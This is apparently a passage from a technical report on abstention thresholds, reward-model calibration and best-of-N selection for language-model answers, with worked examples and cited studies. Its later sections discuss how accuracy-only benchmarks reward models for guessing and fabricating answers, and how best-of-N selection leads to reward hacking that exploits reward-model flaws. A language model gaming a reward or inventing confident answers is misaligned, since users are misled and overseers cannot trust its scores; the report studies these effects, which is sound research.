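A verifier can also learn from a question that every candidate got wrong, such as the one about the church tower. A reward model would learn only which wrong number people preferred from a comparison between two of those candidates.

Training a reward model on 1s and 0s doesn't make its scores comparable between questions if the labels come from comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some models to output 1 for the answer people chose and 0 for the one they rejected. In a test on HelpSteer, the top 30% of answers by these scores had an average rating of 3.05, about the same as with Bradley–Terry training (3.04). Training on the actual ratings gave 3.22. Every question supplies one 1 and one 0, so the chosen-or-rejected labels have the same average for every question and contain no information about which questions got good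 answers.

Comparing answers across questions can fix the questions' relative score levels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt and make a theoretical case for mixing prompts. If a labeller compares an answer to question x₁ with an answer to question x₂, the gap between the scores includes c(x₁) − c(x₂), which does not cancel. Once enough comparisons link all the questions, only one shared constant remains free, and the choice of τ can absorb it. Labellers would probably find these comparisons difficult, since they would have to decide, say, whether a recipe answers its question better than a proof answers another.

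### Logistic calibration

A developer who already has a reward model may prefer to convert its scores into probabilities. A *calibrated score* is one that can be read as a probability: of the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% are correct. The standard conversion is logistic calibration, also known as Platt scaling:

p = σ(a·r + b).

Here r is the reward score and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The developer fits a and b to labelled answers, using the same loss as for a verifier. Changing b moves the whole scale up or down, and changing a stretches or compresses it.

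This makes the threshold easier to interpret, but it cannot correct offsets that differ by question. As long as a is positive, a higher reward always gives a higher probability, so showing answers with p of at least t is the same as showing those with a reward of at least (log(t / (1 − t)) − b) / a. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a global fit of this kind, a straight line, and it did not change the quality of the selected answers for any of the six reward models.

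Suppose a system receives two kinds of question in equal numbers. For the first kind, σ(r) is the true probability that an answer is correct. For the second, the reward model adds 2 to every score. An answer with a reward of 1.5 is then correct 82% of the time for the first kind and 38% for the second. A global fit would assign both the average, roughly 60%, so a system that answers whenever p is above 50% would show both answers, even though the second is probably wrong.

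Letting b depend on the question would solve this, if the developer could estimate b for each question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried several methods, such as adding the average reward of the extra answers as a second input or predicting a correction from the text of the prompt. None clearly beat the raw scores. They had only 378 prompts and fitted each method on about half of them, so the methods might do better with a larger calibration set.

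A report that a reward model is "well calibrated" may not show that a given score means the same thing for different questions. *WildReward* (2026) reports an average gap of only 2.76 percentage points between its reward model's confidence and its actual accuracy after Platt scaling. But the scaling formula uses the difference between two answers' scores, so any offset common to both cancels out. The small gap therefore applies only to the model's confidence about which of two answers is better.

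### Letting labellers reject every answer

Rho and Lee change the comparison by showing labellers one or more answers to a question and letting them choose one or reject them all. Economists call the choice to take none of the goods on offer the *outside option*. HelpSteer2's preference data already included a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its creators used the label only to discard those cases.

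The model assumes that a labeller attaches a value to each answer and to rejecting them all, that each value includes some random variation, and that the labeller takes the option with the highest value. Let Rᵢ be the value of answer yᵢ minus the value of rejecting everything, leaving out the random part. Rejection itself then has a value of 0. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard assumption in models of choice, the probabilities for J answers are

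Pr(choose yᵢ) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)),

Pr(reject all) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)).

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), the term for rejection. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of whatever the labeller did. If the labeller chose yᵢ, it is

loss = log(1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)) − Rᵢ,

and if the labeller rejected everything, only the logarithm remains. Adding a constant to all the answers' scores now changes the loss, because the value of rejection stays at 0. For question B the effect is large:

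| | Scores −0.5 and −1.0 | Scores 1.5 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller chooses the first answer | 31% | 55% |
| Labeller chooses the second answer | 19% | 33% |
| Labeller rejects both | 51% | 12% |

In both columns, the first answer is about 1.65 times as likely to win as the second, so the columns give the same ranking information. But they predict very different rejection rates, and the labels show which prediction is more accurate.

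Zero acquires a meaning in the same way. Dividing the first formula by the second gives

Rᵢ = log Pr(choose yᵢ) − log Pr(reject all).

A score of zero means that labellers are as likely to pick the answer as to reject everything. Labellers shown a single answer accept it with probability σ(Rᵢ), which is 50% at a score of zero. Rho and Lee treat any answer above zero as acceptable, but 50% is a low standard for many uses. Showing only answers that at least 90% of labellers would accept requires a threshold of log 9, or about 2.2.

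The standard may also vary with the question. Labellers might reject a date that is off by one year but accept a poem with a weak line. Rho and Lee intend a positive score to mean "good enough for this question", and the reward model learns the varying standard without estimating it separately. The labellers still set that standard, so if a convincing quotation leads them to accept a false answer, that answer will get a positive score.

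The meaning of zero also depends on keeping the labels in their natural proportions. Suppose labellers see two answers at a time, reject both in 60% of cases, and choose each answer in 20%. By Rho and Lee's formula, rebalancing the data so that all three outcomes are equally common would add log 3, about 1.1, to every score. An answer that only 25% of labellers would accept on its own would then score zero and appear to have even odds of being accepted. Rho and Lee advise treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model needs improvement, not as an imbalance to correct.

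The formula assumes that random variation is independent across answers, which is a weakness for best-of-N because its candidates often resemble each other. Suppose labellers see two copies of an answer that scores zero. The formula predicts that they will reject both a third of the time. But a labeller who dislikes one copy will dislike the other, so the true rate should be a half. Rho and Lee acknowledge that similar alternatives would need a more complex model. They have also tested the method only with simulated labellers, whose choices were generated with the formula, so how well the formula describes people is unknown.

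### Scores that need no reward model

The same question of comparability arises for scores from the language model itself. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested four such scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They generated 100 candidates per problem with each of two versions of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, a base version and a chat version further trained to follow instructions. They then pooled the candidates for all problems and measured the rank correlation between score and correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They repeated this for hard problems, on which fewer than half of the candidates were correct.

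| Score | Base, all | Base, hard | Chat, all | Chat, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the whole answer | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Average likelihood per token | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Likelihood with extra reasoning in the prompt, divided by likelihood without it | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.32 | −0.02 |
| Self-verification | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

In self-verification, the model takes a problem and a candidate solution and classifies the solution as correct or incorrect. The score is computed from the probabilities it assigns to those two verdicts. This score was most reliable on hard problems, where abstention matters most.

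The likelihood of a whole answer did well on the chat version's full set but lost most of its value on the hard problems. It is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. At an average probability of 0.9 per token, a 200-token solution has a likelihood about 38,000 times lower than a 100-token one, whether or not either is correct. A global threshold would favor problems with short solutions. Averaging per token removes the effect of length, but the average mostly measures how predictable the wording is, and the chat version wrote wrong answers fluently.

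Putting self-verification scores on a fixed probability scale does not guarantee that they are comparable between questions, although Cheng and colleagues argue that it does. If a model is overconfident in geometry but not in algebra, the same score means a lower chance of being correct in geometry. The correlations are better evidence, but they mix the ranking of candidates for one problem with the comparison between problems. They also depend only on order, so they cannot show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct.

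The test did not include a trained reward model, but its results fit with GopherCite, where a threshold on the reward score worked better than one on likelihood.

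## Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A developer who can quantify that difference and has calibrated scores can calculate the threshold with simple algebra. Neither condition is easy to meet, and the most common way of testing language models makes having no threshold look best.

### The rule for a single question

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the winning candidate has a probability p of being correct, showing it earns on average

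p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c.

This is above zero, and therefore better than abstaining, when

p > t, where t = c / (1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer, c | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold, t | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

With c = 4, one wrong answer cancels out four correct ones, so answering raises the expected score only if the odds of being right are better than four to one.

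This is Chow's rule, from the 1957 and 1970 papers on character recognition. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) points out that Chow worked out the best policy in 1957 both for a fixed penalty per abstention and for a cap on how often the machine may abstain.

Abstaining may also deserve a penalty of d points, because the user has to look elsewhere or an expert has to step in. The threshold then becomes (c − d) / (1 + c). With c = 4 and d = 0.5, the penalty lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7.

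The formula does not include the quality of the language model. A better model will produce more answers that score above t, but that is no reason to change t.

### From a probability to a score

The system compares reward scores with τ, not probabilities with t, so the developer has to translate. With logistic calibration, the conversion given in the previous section becomes simpler, because t / (1 − t) is just c. If a and b are the two numbers fitted to labelled answers, the score threshold is

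τ = (log c − b) / a.

If a = 2 and b = −1, a penalty of 4 gives τ = 1.19 and a penalty of 9 gives τ = 1.60. The developer should fit a and b on labelled best-of-N winners, because the threshold will apply to those answers.

Skipping the calibration can lower the score considerably. In their trivia experiment, Terven and colleagues first used the language model's raw estimates of whether its answers were true as probabilities, with t set to 0.65 and 0.85. On average, the system answered 71% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, which scored worse than never answering. Applying logistic calibration to the estimates produced the baseline described earlier, with 20% coverage and 23% selective error, and raised the score slightly above zero.

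A developer can also choose τ without estimating probabilities, by trying many values on a calibration set and keeping the one that earns the most points. For the ten scored answers from the start of the report, with c = 4, the system gives four correct answers and one wrong one at τ = 1.0, for a total of 0. At τ = 1.6 it gives three correct answers and no wrong ones, for a total of 3. But if one of those three answers had been labeled wrong, the total would be −2, so a direct search needs far more than ten questions. Logistic calibration is more stable with few labels because it estimates only two numbers, but it will be inaccurate if the true relation between score and correctness isn't logistic.

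### Ten questions and their coverage–error curve

The table covers ten questions whose winners have known probabilities of being correct, again with c = 4 and so t = 0.8. Each row adds one question to those above it.

| Questions answered | Probability for the one just added | Selective error | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 3.0% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 4.0% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 5.3% | 2.20 |
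| 4 | 0.88 | 7.0% | 2.60 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 9.4% | 2.65 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 12.2% | 2.35 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 15.3% | 1.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 19.4% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 24.4% | −2.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 30.0% | −5.00 |

Utility peaks when the system gives five answers, the ones above 0.8. On average, 4.53 of these are correct and 0.47 are wrong, so the utility is 4.53 − 4 × 0.47 = 2.65. Answering all ten gives 7 − 4 × 3 = −5, which is much worse than answering none. The exact threshold hardly matters near the peak, because four, five or six answers all give between 2.35 and 2.65. A developer who is unsure whether c is 3 or 5 can therefore probably still choose a good threshold.

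Utility per question also equals coverage × (1 − (1 + c) × selective error). With c = 4, utility is therefore positive only when selective error is below 20%.

The *coverage–error curve* plots selective error against coverage. For these ten questions, raising the threshold lowers both, with error falling from 30% at full coverage to 15% at 70% coverage, 9% at 50%, and 3% when only one question gets an answer. The curve is steepest near full coverage, where the threshold removes the worst answers.

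With seven right answers and three wrong ones, a useless score gives a flat line at 30% expected error, because raising the threshold removes right and wrong answers at the same rate. A perfect score would give zero error up to 70% coverage, after which the curve would climb to 30%. A score that tends to rank wrong answers highest gives a curve that rises as coverage falls.

All these curves meet at the right edge, where the threshold removes nothing. Improving the language model lowers that endpoint, while improving the scorer lowers the rest of the curve.

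The table's error rates came from the probabilities, so calculating them required no labels. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* shows more generally that the error rate of an optimal system can be calculated from how its rejection rate changes with the threshold. When the probabilities are estimates, though, a developer still has to count real errors, because overconfident estimates would make the calculated error rates much too low.

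### By cost, by coverage or by error

Chow's rule requires a value for c, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that such costs are hard to define in some applications. A developer can avoid choosing c by fixing the coverage and accepting whatever error results, or by fixing the highest acceptable selective error and answering as many questions as that allows. If the probabilities are right, all three methods release answers in the same order, from most to least likely to be correct, and differ only in where they stop.

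On the ten questions above, a cost of 4, a coverage of 50% and an error limit of 10% all lead to the same five answers. Now suppose the questions get harder, and the winners' probabilities are 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Setting | Questions answered | Selective error | Expected utility at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 4 | 2 | 15.5% | 0.45 |
| Coverage of 50% | 5 | 27.8% | −1.95 |
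| Error of at most 10% | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The coverage target does worst here, because it forces the system to answer questions it will often get wrong. It makes sense when something else limits the number of abstentions, such as when staff can handle only thirty referred questions a day. The error limit is easy to explain to users, but it makes the system abstain on the harder set, where even the best answer has a 12% chance of being wrong. The limit also has to hold for future questions, not just the calibration set, which requires the statistical guarantees covered later in the report.

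An error limit of 20% differs from t = 0.8 because the limit applies to the average of the released answers, while t applies to each one. On the original ten questions, a 20% limit would allow eight answers, including one barely more than 50% likely to be correct, because the safer answers keep the average error within the limit. Releasing all eight would eliminate almost all the utility.

GopherCite's headline results used a coverage of 70%, which implies an unstated judgment about how the harm of a bad answer compares with the benefit of a good one. By the rough counts given earlier, the system withheld 20 good and 15 bad answers on Natural Questions. That was worthwhile only if the harm of a bad answer was at least 1.3 times the benefit of a good one. On ELI5, where it withheld 13 good and 23 bad answers, a ratio of about 0.6 was enough.

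### Who pays for each kind of mistake

The person who sets the threshold is usually not the one harmed by the resulting errors. The harm from a false acceptance falls on the user who believes the answer and on anyone affected by what that user does next. Often nobody discovers the error. A false abstention deprives the user of a correct answer and wastes some of their time, and the user notices right away. Operators probably hear more complaints about abstentions than about errors, which could push them toward a threshold that is too low. Where "I don't know" passes the question to a human expert, the operator also has to pay for the expert's time.

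The best threshold also depends on the user. In the ten-question example, someone with c = 1 would want eight answers and someone with c = 9 would want only three. A shared threshold of 0.8 withholds three answers the first person would want and shows the second person two that are too risky for them.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A developer who hasn't set a value for c might choose the τ that does best on a benchmark. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. This is equivalent to setting c = 0 and t = 0. In the ten-question example, answering everything yields an average of seven correct answers, while Chow's rule at c = 4 yields 4.53. For a fixed set of winners, raising the threshold cannot raise accuracy.

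*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why language models keep making things up. It compares the models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where a guess might earn a point and a blank never does. Of the ten influential benchmarks it examines, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

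The journal version, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers as the other model. Deducting more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking.

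Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, including the penalty for a wrong answer. They tested this on four leading models using a simple abstention method. Each model wrote two answers, checked whether they agreed, and abstained if they did not. When the questions did not state the scoring rule, the method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score at a penalty of c = 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions stated the rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero.

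At zero penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers had the models pick the better of their two answers, which is best-of-N with N = 2. The improvement therefore came from selection and does not show whether abstention helps.

Stating the rule also did not make the models cautious enough. They mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

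One objection to the wider argument is that tests of hallucination and calibration already exist. Kalai and colleagues reply that a few such tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. They add that calibration error measures something else, since a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a perfect calibration score. Another objection is that accuracy might eventually reach 100%. They answer that some questions, such as those about unpublished birthdays, will remain unanswerable.

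*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument that scoring rewards guessing is weaker for open-ended questions than for multiple-choice ones. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. When a model has to write its own answer, guessing gains little unless the model has some idea of the answer. A random birthday is right once in 365 times, so the incentive to invent one is tiny.

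The experiments show which behavior a score would favor, but not how much leaderboards have influenced how companies train their models. Human preferences may matter as much. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, so training a model to score well on them can discourage "I don't know" even where no benchmark is involved.

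Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how harmful a mistake would be, and that the harm depends on the subject. A made-up acronym, for example, does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. A separate threshold lets the operator set c for a whole application without relying on the language model to follow a scoring rule. It also makes abstentions easy to count, because no one has to decide whether a reply in the model's own words counts as abstaining. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a language model grading such replies as correct, wrong or abstaining agreed with the researchers' checked labels 97% of the time, compared with 84% for a grader that used fixed text-matching rules.

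### Filtering before ranking

So far the system has picked the highest-scoring candidate and then compared its score with τ. It could instead discard every candidate below τ and pick the best of the rest. With a single score, the two procedures give identical results, because if any candidate clears τ, the highest-scoring one does too, and both procedures pick it.

With two scores, the order in which they are used matters. Suppose a reward model measures how much people like an answer, a verifier estimates the probability that it is correct, and the threshold t is 0.8.

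| Candidate | Reward score | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1887, to enormous crowds. | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| It opened in 1889, for the World's Fair in Paris. | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| 1889. | 1.1 | 0.90 |

A system that ranks first picks 1887, which fails the check, so it returns "I don't know". A system that filters first drops 1887 and returns the second answer. Filtering first never answers fewer questions, because if the top-ranked answer passes the check, it is still ranked first after filtering.

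The drawback of filtering first is that bad candidates get more chances to pass. Suppose all sixteen candidates for a question are wrong and the verifier mistakenly passes each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. If ranking comes first, the verifier checks only the top candidate, so the risk of showing the user a wrong answer is 5%. If filtering comes first, it checks all sixteen, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Candidates for the same question tend to resemble each other, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

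LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, is an early example of filtering first. As *LaMDA* (2022) describes, the model generated several replies and predicted for each one whether people would consider it safe. The system removed replies whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted probability that raters would give the reply that label. One network did both the writing and the scoring, so each extra judgement required processing only a few more tokens.

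Keeping safety out of the sum prevents an unsafe reply from being selected because it is very interesting. Such a filter also needs a fallback for when no reply passes. The developers reported clear gains in safety and quality, but they had also trained the model further on dialogue that passed the same scorers, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

The LaMDA developers also faced the reverse of the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe. A measure that never penalizes abstention is as easy to game as one that always does. In an earlier Google study, a trivial program replied "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement, and raters found 70% of its replies sensible, more than for some large dialogue models. LaMDA's ranking therefore also rewarded specific replies.

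### When one threshold suits some groups and not others

A coverage–error curve is an average, and it can improve while some users get worse answers. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 80 from group A and 20 from group B:

| | No threshold | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 80 wrong (10%) | 1 of 50 wrong (2%) |
| Group B | 12 of 20 wrong (60%) | 7 of 10 wrong (70%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 100 wrong (20%) | 8 of 60 wrong (13%) |

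The overall error falls by a third, but the answers that members of group B receive are now more likely to be wrong.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in real data. The paper studied classifiers, which choose from fixed labels, on five datasets of photos, X-rays or text where a misleading clue often accompanies the right label. For example, many patients with fluid around the lungs already have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

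Raising the threshold reduced average error on all five datasets, but results varied for the group with the highest error. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair color in photos of celebrities, that group's error rose. On three other datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, every group's error fell as overall coverage dropped to half. The worst group's error fell from 35% to 25% and the next-worst group's from 23% to 5%, so the gap between them widened from 12 to 20 percentage points.

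To explain this, Jones and colleagues gave each prediction a *margin*, equal to the model's confidence, with a plus sign if the prediction was right and a minus sign if it was wrong. A threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins form a symmetric bell curve centered above zero, most of the remaining predictions are right. If the center is below zero, most are wrong, and a stricter threshold increases the proportion that are wrong. For such curves, the center is above zero when accuracy without a threshold is above 50%, and below zero when it is below 50%. The 50% figure may not apply to written answers scored by a reward model, but the same effect could occur, because it requires only a group in which the reward model often gives wrong answers high scores.

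A later result shows that the same threshold can work much better on some kinds of question than on others. Terven and colleagues calibrated their trained scorer on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open. With t = 0.85, at most 15% of the released answers should have been wrong, but the error rate was 11% on TriviaQA and 34% on NQ-Open. The automatic grading counted some valid answers as wrong because they were worded differently. A partial manual review brought the scorer's average result on NQ-Open closer to that of never answering, but not above it.

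One remedy is to use several thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on satellite and aerial images with a separate threshold for each class. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) also learns a threshold for each class. A question-answering system has no fixed classes, so its developer would have to sort questions, for example by topic or length, and label enough answers of each kind. Separate thresholds help if the scores for one kind of question are merely too high or too low, but no threshold will fix a scorer that ranks wrong answers above right ones, as the classifier did for one group in CelebA.

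Jones and colleagues instead changed the training to minimize the error of whichever group is doing worst. The groups then had similar accuracy to begin with, and raising the threshold helped all of them. This training requires a group label for each example, which developers often lack.

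## How taking the highest of N scores misleads

A threshold τ that works well for single answers can fail when the system picks the best of 64. On average, the selected answer's score overstates its quality, and this error grows with N. On questions that the language model cannot answer, a larger N also makes it more likely that at least one wrong answer scores above τ.

### Why the winner's score is too high

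Every score reflects both the quality of an answer and some error by the reward model, so picking the highest score favors answers that are better or that the reward model overrates. All four candidates in the church tower example were wrong, so "112 steps" won only because the reward model overrated it the most.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the average overestimate when quality and error both follow bell curves:

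overestimate = (1 − λ) × s × m_N.

Here, s is the standard deviation of the scores for one question's candidates. The *reliability* λ is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences in quality. The last factor, m_N, is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table uses s = 1 and λ = 0.6.

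| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's score above the average candidate (m_N) | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| Real gain in quality | 0 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Overestimate | 0 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

In this model, the winner's quality improves as N grows, but its score rises faster. A more reliable scorer greatly reduces the overestimate. With λ = 0.9, the overestimate at N = 64 would be 0.23, less than at N = 4 with λ = 0.6.

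*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this kind of calculation on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, which Hu and Tang compared on a small set of test items and on a separate, larger set. The bell-curve model predicted the share of the winner's measured advantage that was real, with an average error of 0.06. With 16 test items, that share was between 1% and 51%. The experiment supports the statistics, but it did not involve reward models, so it does not show how large the overestimate is in best-of-N.

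A threshold also inflates scores, even at N = 1. Across many answers whose true value is one standard deviation of the error below τ, the error in the score averages zero. Among those whose scores clear τ, Hu and Tang calculate that it averages 1.53 standard deviations.

The overestimate in the formula adds to any error that raises all of a question's scores equally, such as the offsets discussed earlier.

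### How false acceptances grow with N

Suppose the language model cannot answer a question, and each bad candidate has a 2% chance of clearing the threshold τ. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of N candidates clears it is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 2% for one candidate and about 73% for 64. To bring the chance for 64 candidates back down to 2%, each candidate's chance would have to fall to about 0.03%. If the bad candidates' scores follow a bell curve, τ would have to rise from 2.05 to 3.42 standard deviations above their average.

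The stricter threshold also blocks more good answers. If good candidates score three standard deviations higher than bad ones on average, with the same spread, 83% of them clear the lower threshold and 34% clear the higher one. A pool with six good candidates would still have a 92% chance that at least one clears the higher threshold, but a pool with only one good candidate would usually end in "I don't know".

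When the language model can sometimes answer a question, drawing more candidates can also produce good ones. The table shows the chance of a false acceptance if every good candidate outscores every bad one and each bad candidate still has a 2% chance of clearing τ.

| Share of candidates that are good | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 7.8% | 27.6% | 72.6% |
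| 5% | 1.9% | 6.3% | 12.2% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.5% | under 0.001% | almost zero |

Rho and Lee explain the rise by noting that, for a fixed number of good candidates, adding a bad one can cause a false acceptance but never prevent one. On hard questions, almost every additional candidate is bad, so the risk grows until N is large enough to bring in good ones. If the language model has no chance of producing a good answer, the risk keeps growing with N.

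The effect on selective error depends on the mix of questions. Suppose half the questions are hopeless, as in the top row. On the other half, every candidate is good and has a 50% chance of clearing τ.

| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 26% | 51% | 64% | 86% |
| Selective error | 4% | 8% | 22% | 42% |

By N = 16, the system answers almost all the questions it can get right, so nearly every answer it adds at larger N is wrong. For any one question, an independent candidate with a given score is as likely to be right at N = 64 as at N = 1, but a larger N changes which questions get an answer. A developer who calibrates scores on single answers, or on winners from a smaller N, will therefore underestimate the error rate of best-of-64.

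False acceptances grow more slowly with N when the candidates are similar. If 64 candidates contain only eight distinct wrong answers, and copies get identical scores, the chance of a false acceptance is 15% instead of 73%. If the bad candidates' scores follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 30%. Similarity also concentrates false acceptances on particular questions. When the reward model overrates a claim that most of the pool shares, many candidates clear τ, and drawing a new pool will probably not help.

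*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much random scoring errors can hurt selection. A small language model generated 32 candidate answers for each of 512 grade-school math questions from the GSM8K benchmark. A perfect verifier picked a correct answer for 77.2% of the questions, which was every question with a correct candidate. Randomly reversing 10% of the verdicts lowered this to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%. With 50% reversed, selection did no better than choosing a candidate at random.

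The experiment did not include abstention, but suppose the system said "I don't know" only when the verifier rejected all 32 candidates. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the verifier would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.9³²) of approving at least one candidate on a question where all 32 were wrong. The system would therefore answer almost every question on which it should abstain.

### Thresholds that rise with N

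Rho and Lee propose raising τ as N grows. In their reward model, as described earlier, a score of zero marks the boundary of what is acceptable. They choose the threshold τ_N for N candidates so that

F(τ_N)^N = F(0), or τ_N = F⁻¹(F(0)^(1/N)),

where F(r) is the share of candidates for hard prompts that score r or less. They also never let τ_N fall below zero. The left side is the probability that all N independent candidates score at or below τ_N. The right side is the probability that a single one scores at or below zero. The best of N is then no more likely to clear its threshold than one candidate is to clear zero. If 2% of candidates for hard prompts score above zero, the formula gives the same 0.03% per candidate at N = 64 as the earlier calculation.

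The movie-review experiment described earlier tested this, using a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. A 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3 generated the texts, and the reward model was trained on 10,000 simulated choices.

The thresholds were 0.26 for four candidates, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. The system drew 16 candidates and showed the best one if it scored above 0.60. Otherwise it drew 16 more and compared the best of all 32 with 0.75. The rising thresholds cut false acceptances from 210, reported earlier for 32 candidates and a threshold of zero, to 63.

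| | Threshold 0, N = 32 | Rising thresholds, N up to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable texts shown | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable texts shown | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable texts withheld | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable texts withheld | 177 | 336 |
| Coverage | 87% | 56% |
| Selective error | 12.0% | 5.6% |

(The counts add up to 2,000 in each column, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts, so the percentages are safer to use than the counts.)

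Selective error fell by more than half, but false abstentions rose from 74 to 548. The system gave up 486 acceptable texts to block 147 unacceptable ones. By the rule from the previous section, this trade is worthwhile only if showing an unacceptable text does at least 3.3 times as much harm as showing an acceptable one does good. Rho and Lee did not compare their method with a fixed threshold stricter than zero, so the result shows that stricter thresholds block more unacceptable texts, but not that the threshold has to change with N.

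The way they identify hard prompts is a bigger problem. They drew 150 candidates for each of 500 prompts, counted how many their own reward model scored above zero, and ran a statistical test of whether the true share was below 5%. At the significance level they chose, a prompt counts as hard only if at most one of its 150 candidates scores above zero.

Suppose all 150 candidates for a prompt are bad, but the reward model overrates one in ten, giving about 15 of them scores above zero. The prompt would then not count as hard. The procedure therefore leaves out the prompts most likely to cause false acceptances, and a threshold based on the remaining prompts may be too low for the omitted ones. Labels from people or an independent checker would avoid this, and the sentiment classifier could have supplied them in this experiment.

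Assuming that candidates are independent is less harmful. When candidates resemble each other, the best of N clears a given threshold less often than the formula predicts, so τ_N is too strict on average. But the formula also depends on very rare scores. At 0.03% per candidate, only about one score in 3,000 lies above the threshold, so estimating the threshold well takes many thousands of scores.

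### When more candidates make the winner worse

Choosing from more candidates can also lower the true quality of the winner, a problem researchers call *reward-model overoptimization* or *reward hacking*. The classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), compared the scores of learned reward models with those of a "gold" reward model used as the measure of true quality. As selection got stronger, the learned model's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell. Larger language models wrote better answers but showed very similar amounts of overoptimization.

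The study measured the strength of selection by *KL divergence*, which describes how far a method shifts the distribution of answers away from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-N, it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N.

To see why, let u be the share of the language model's answers that score lower than a given answer. If there are no ties, choosing the highest of N scores makes that answer N × u^(N−1) times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Ties make the divergence smaller.

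| N | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on KL divergence | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.93 |

The bound grows slowly, but it describes an average, and the probability of an individual answer can grow by a factor of almost N. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and always gets the top score. Best-of-N then selects such an answer 6% of the time at N = 64 and 64% of the time at N = 1,024.

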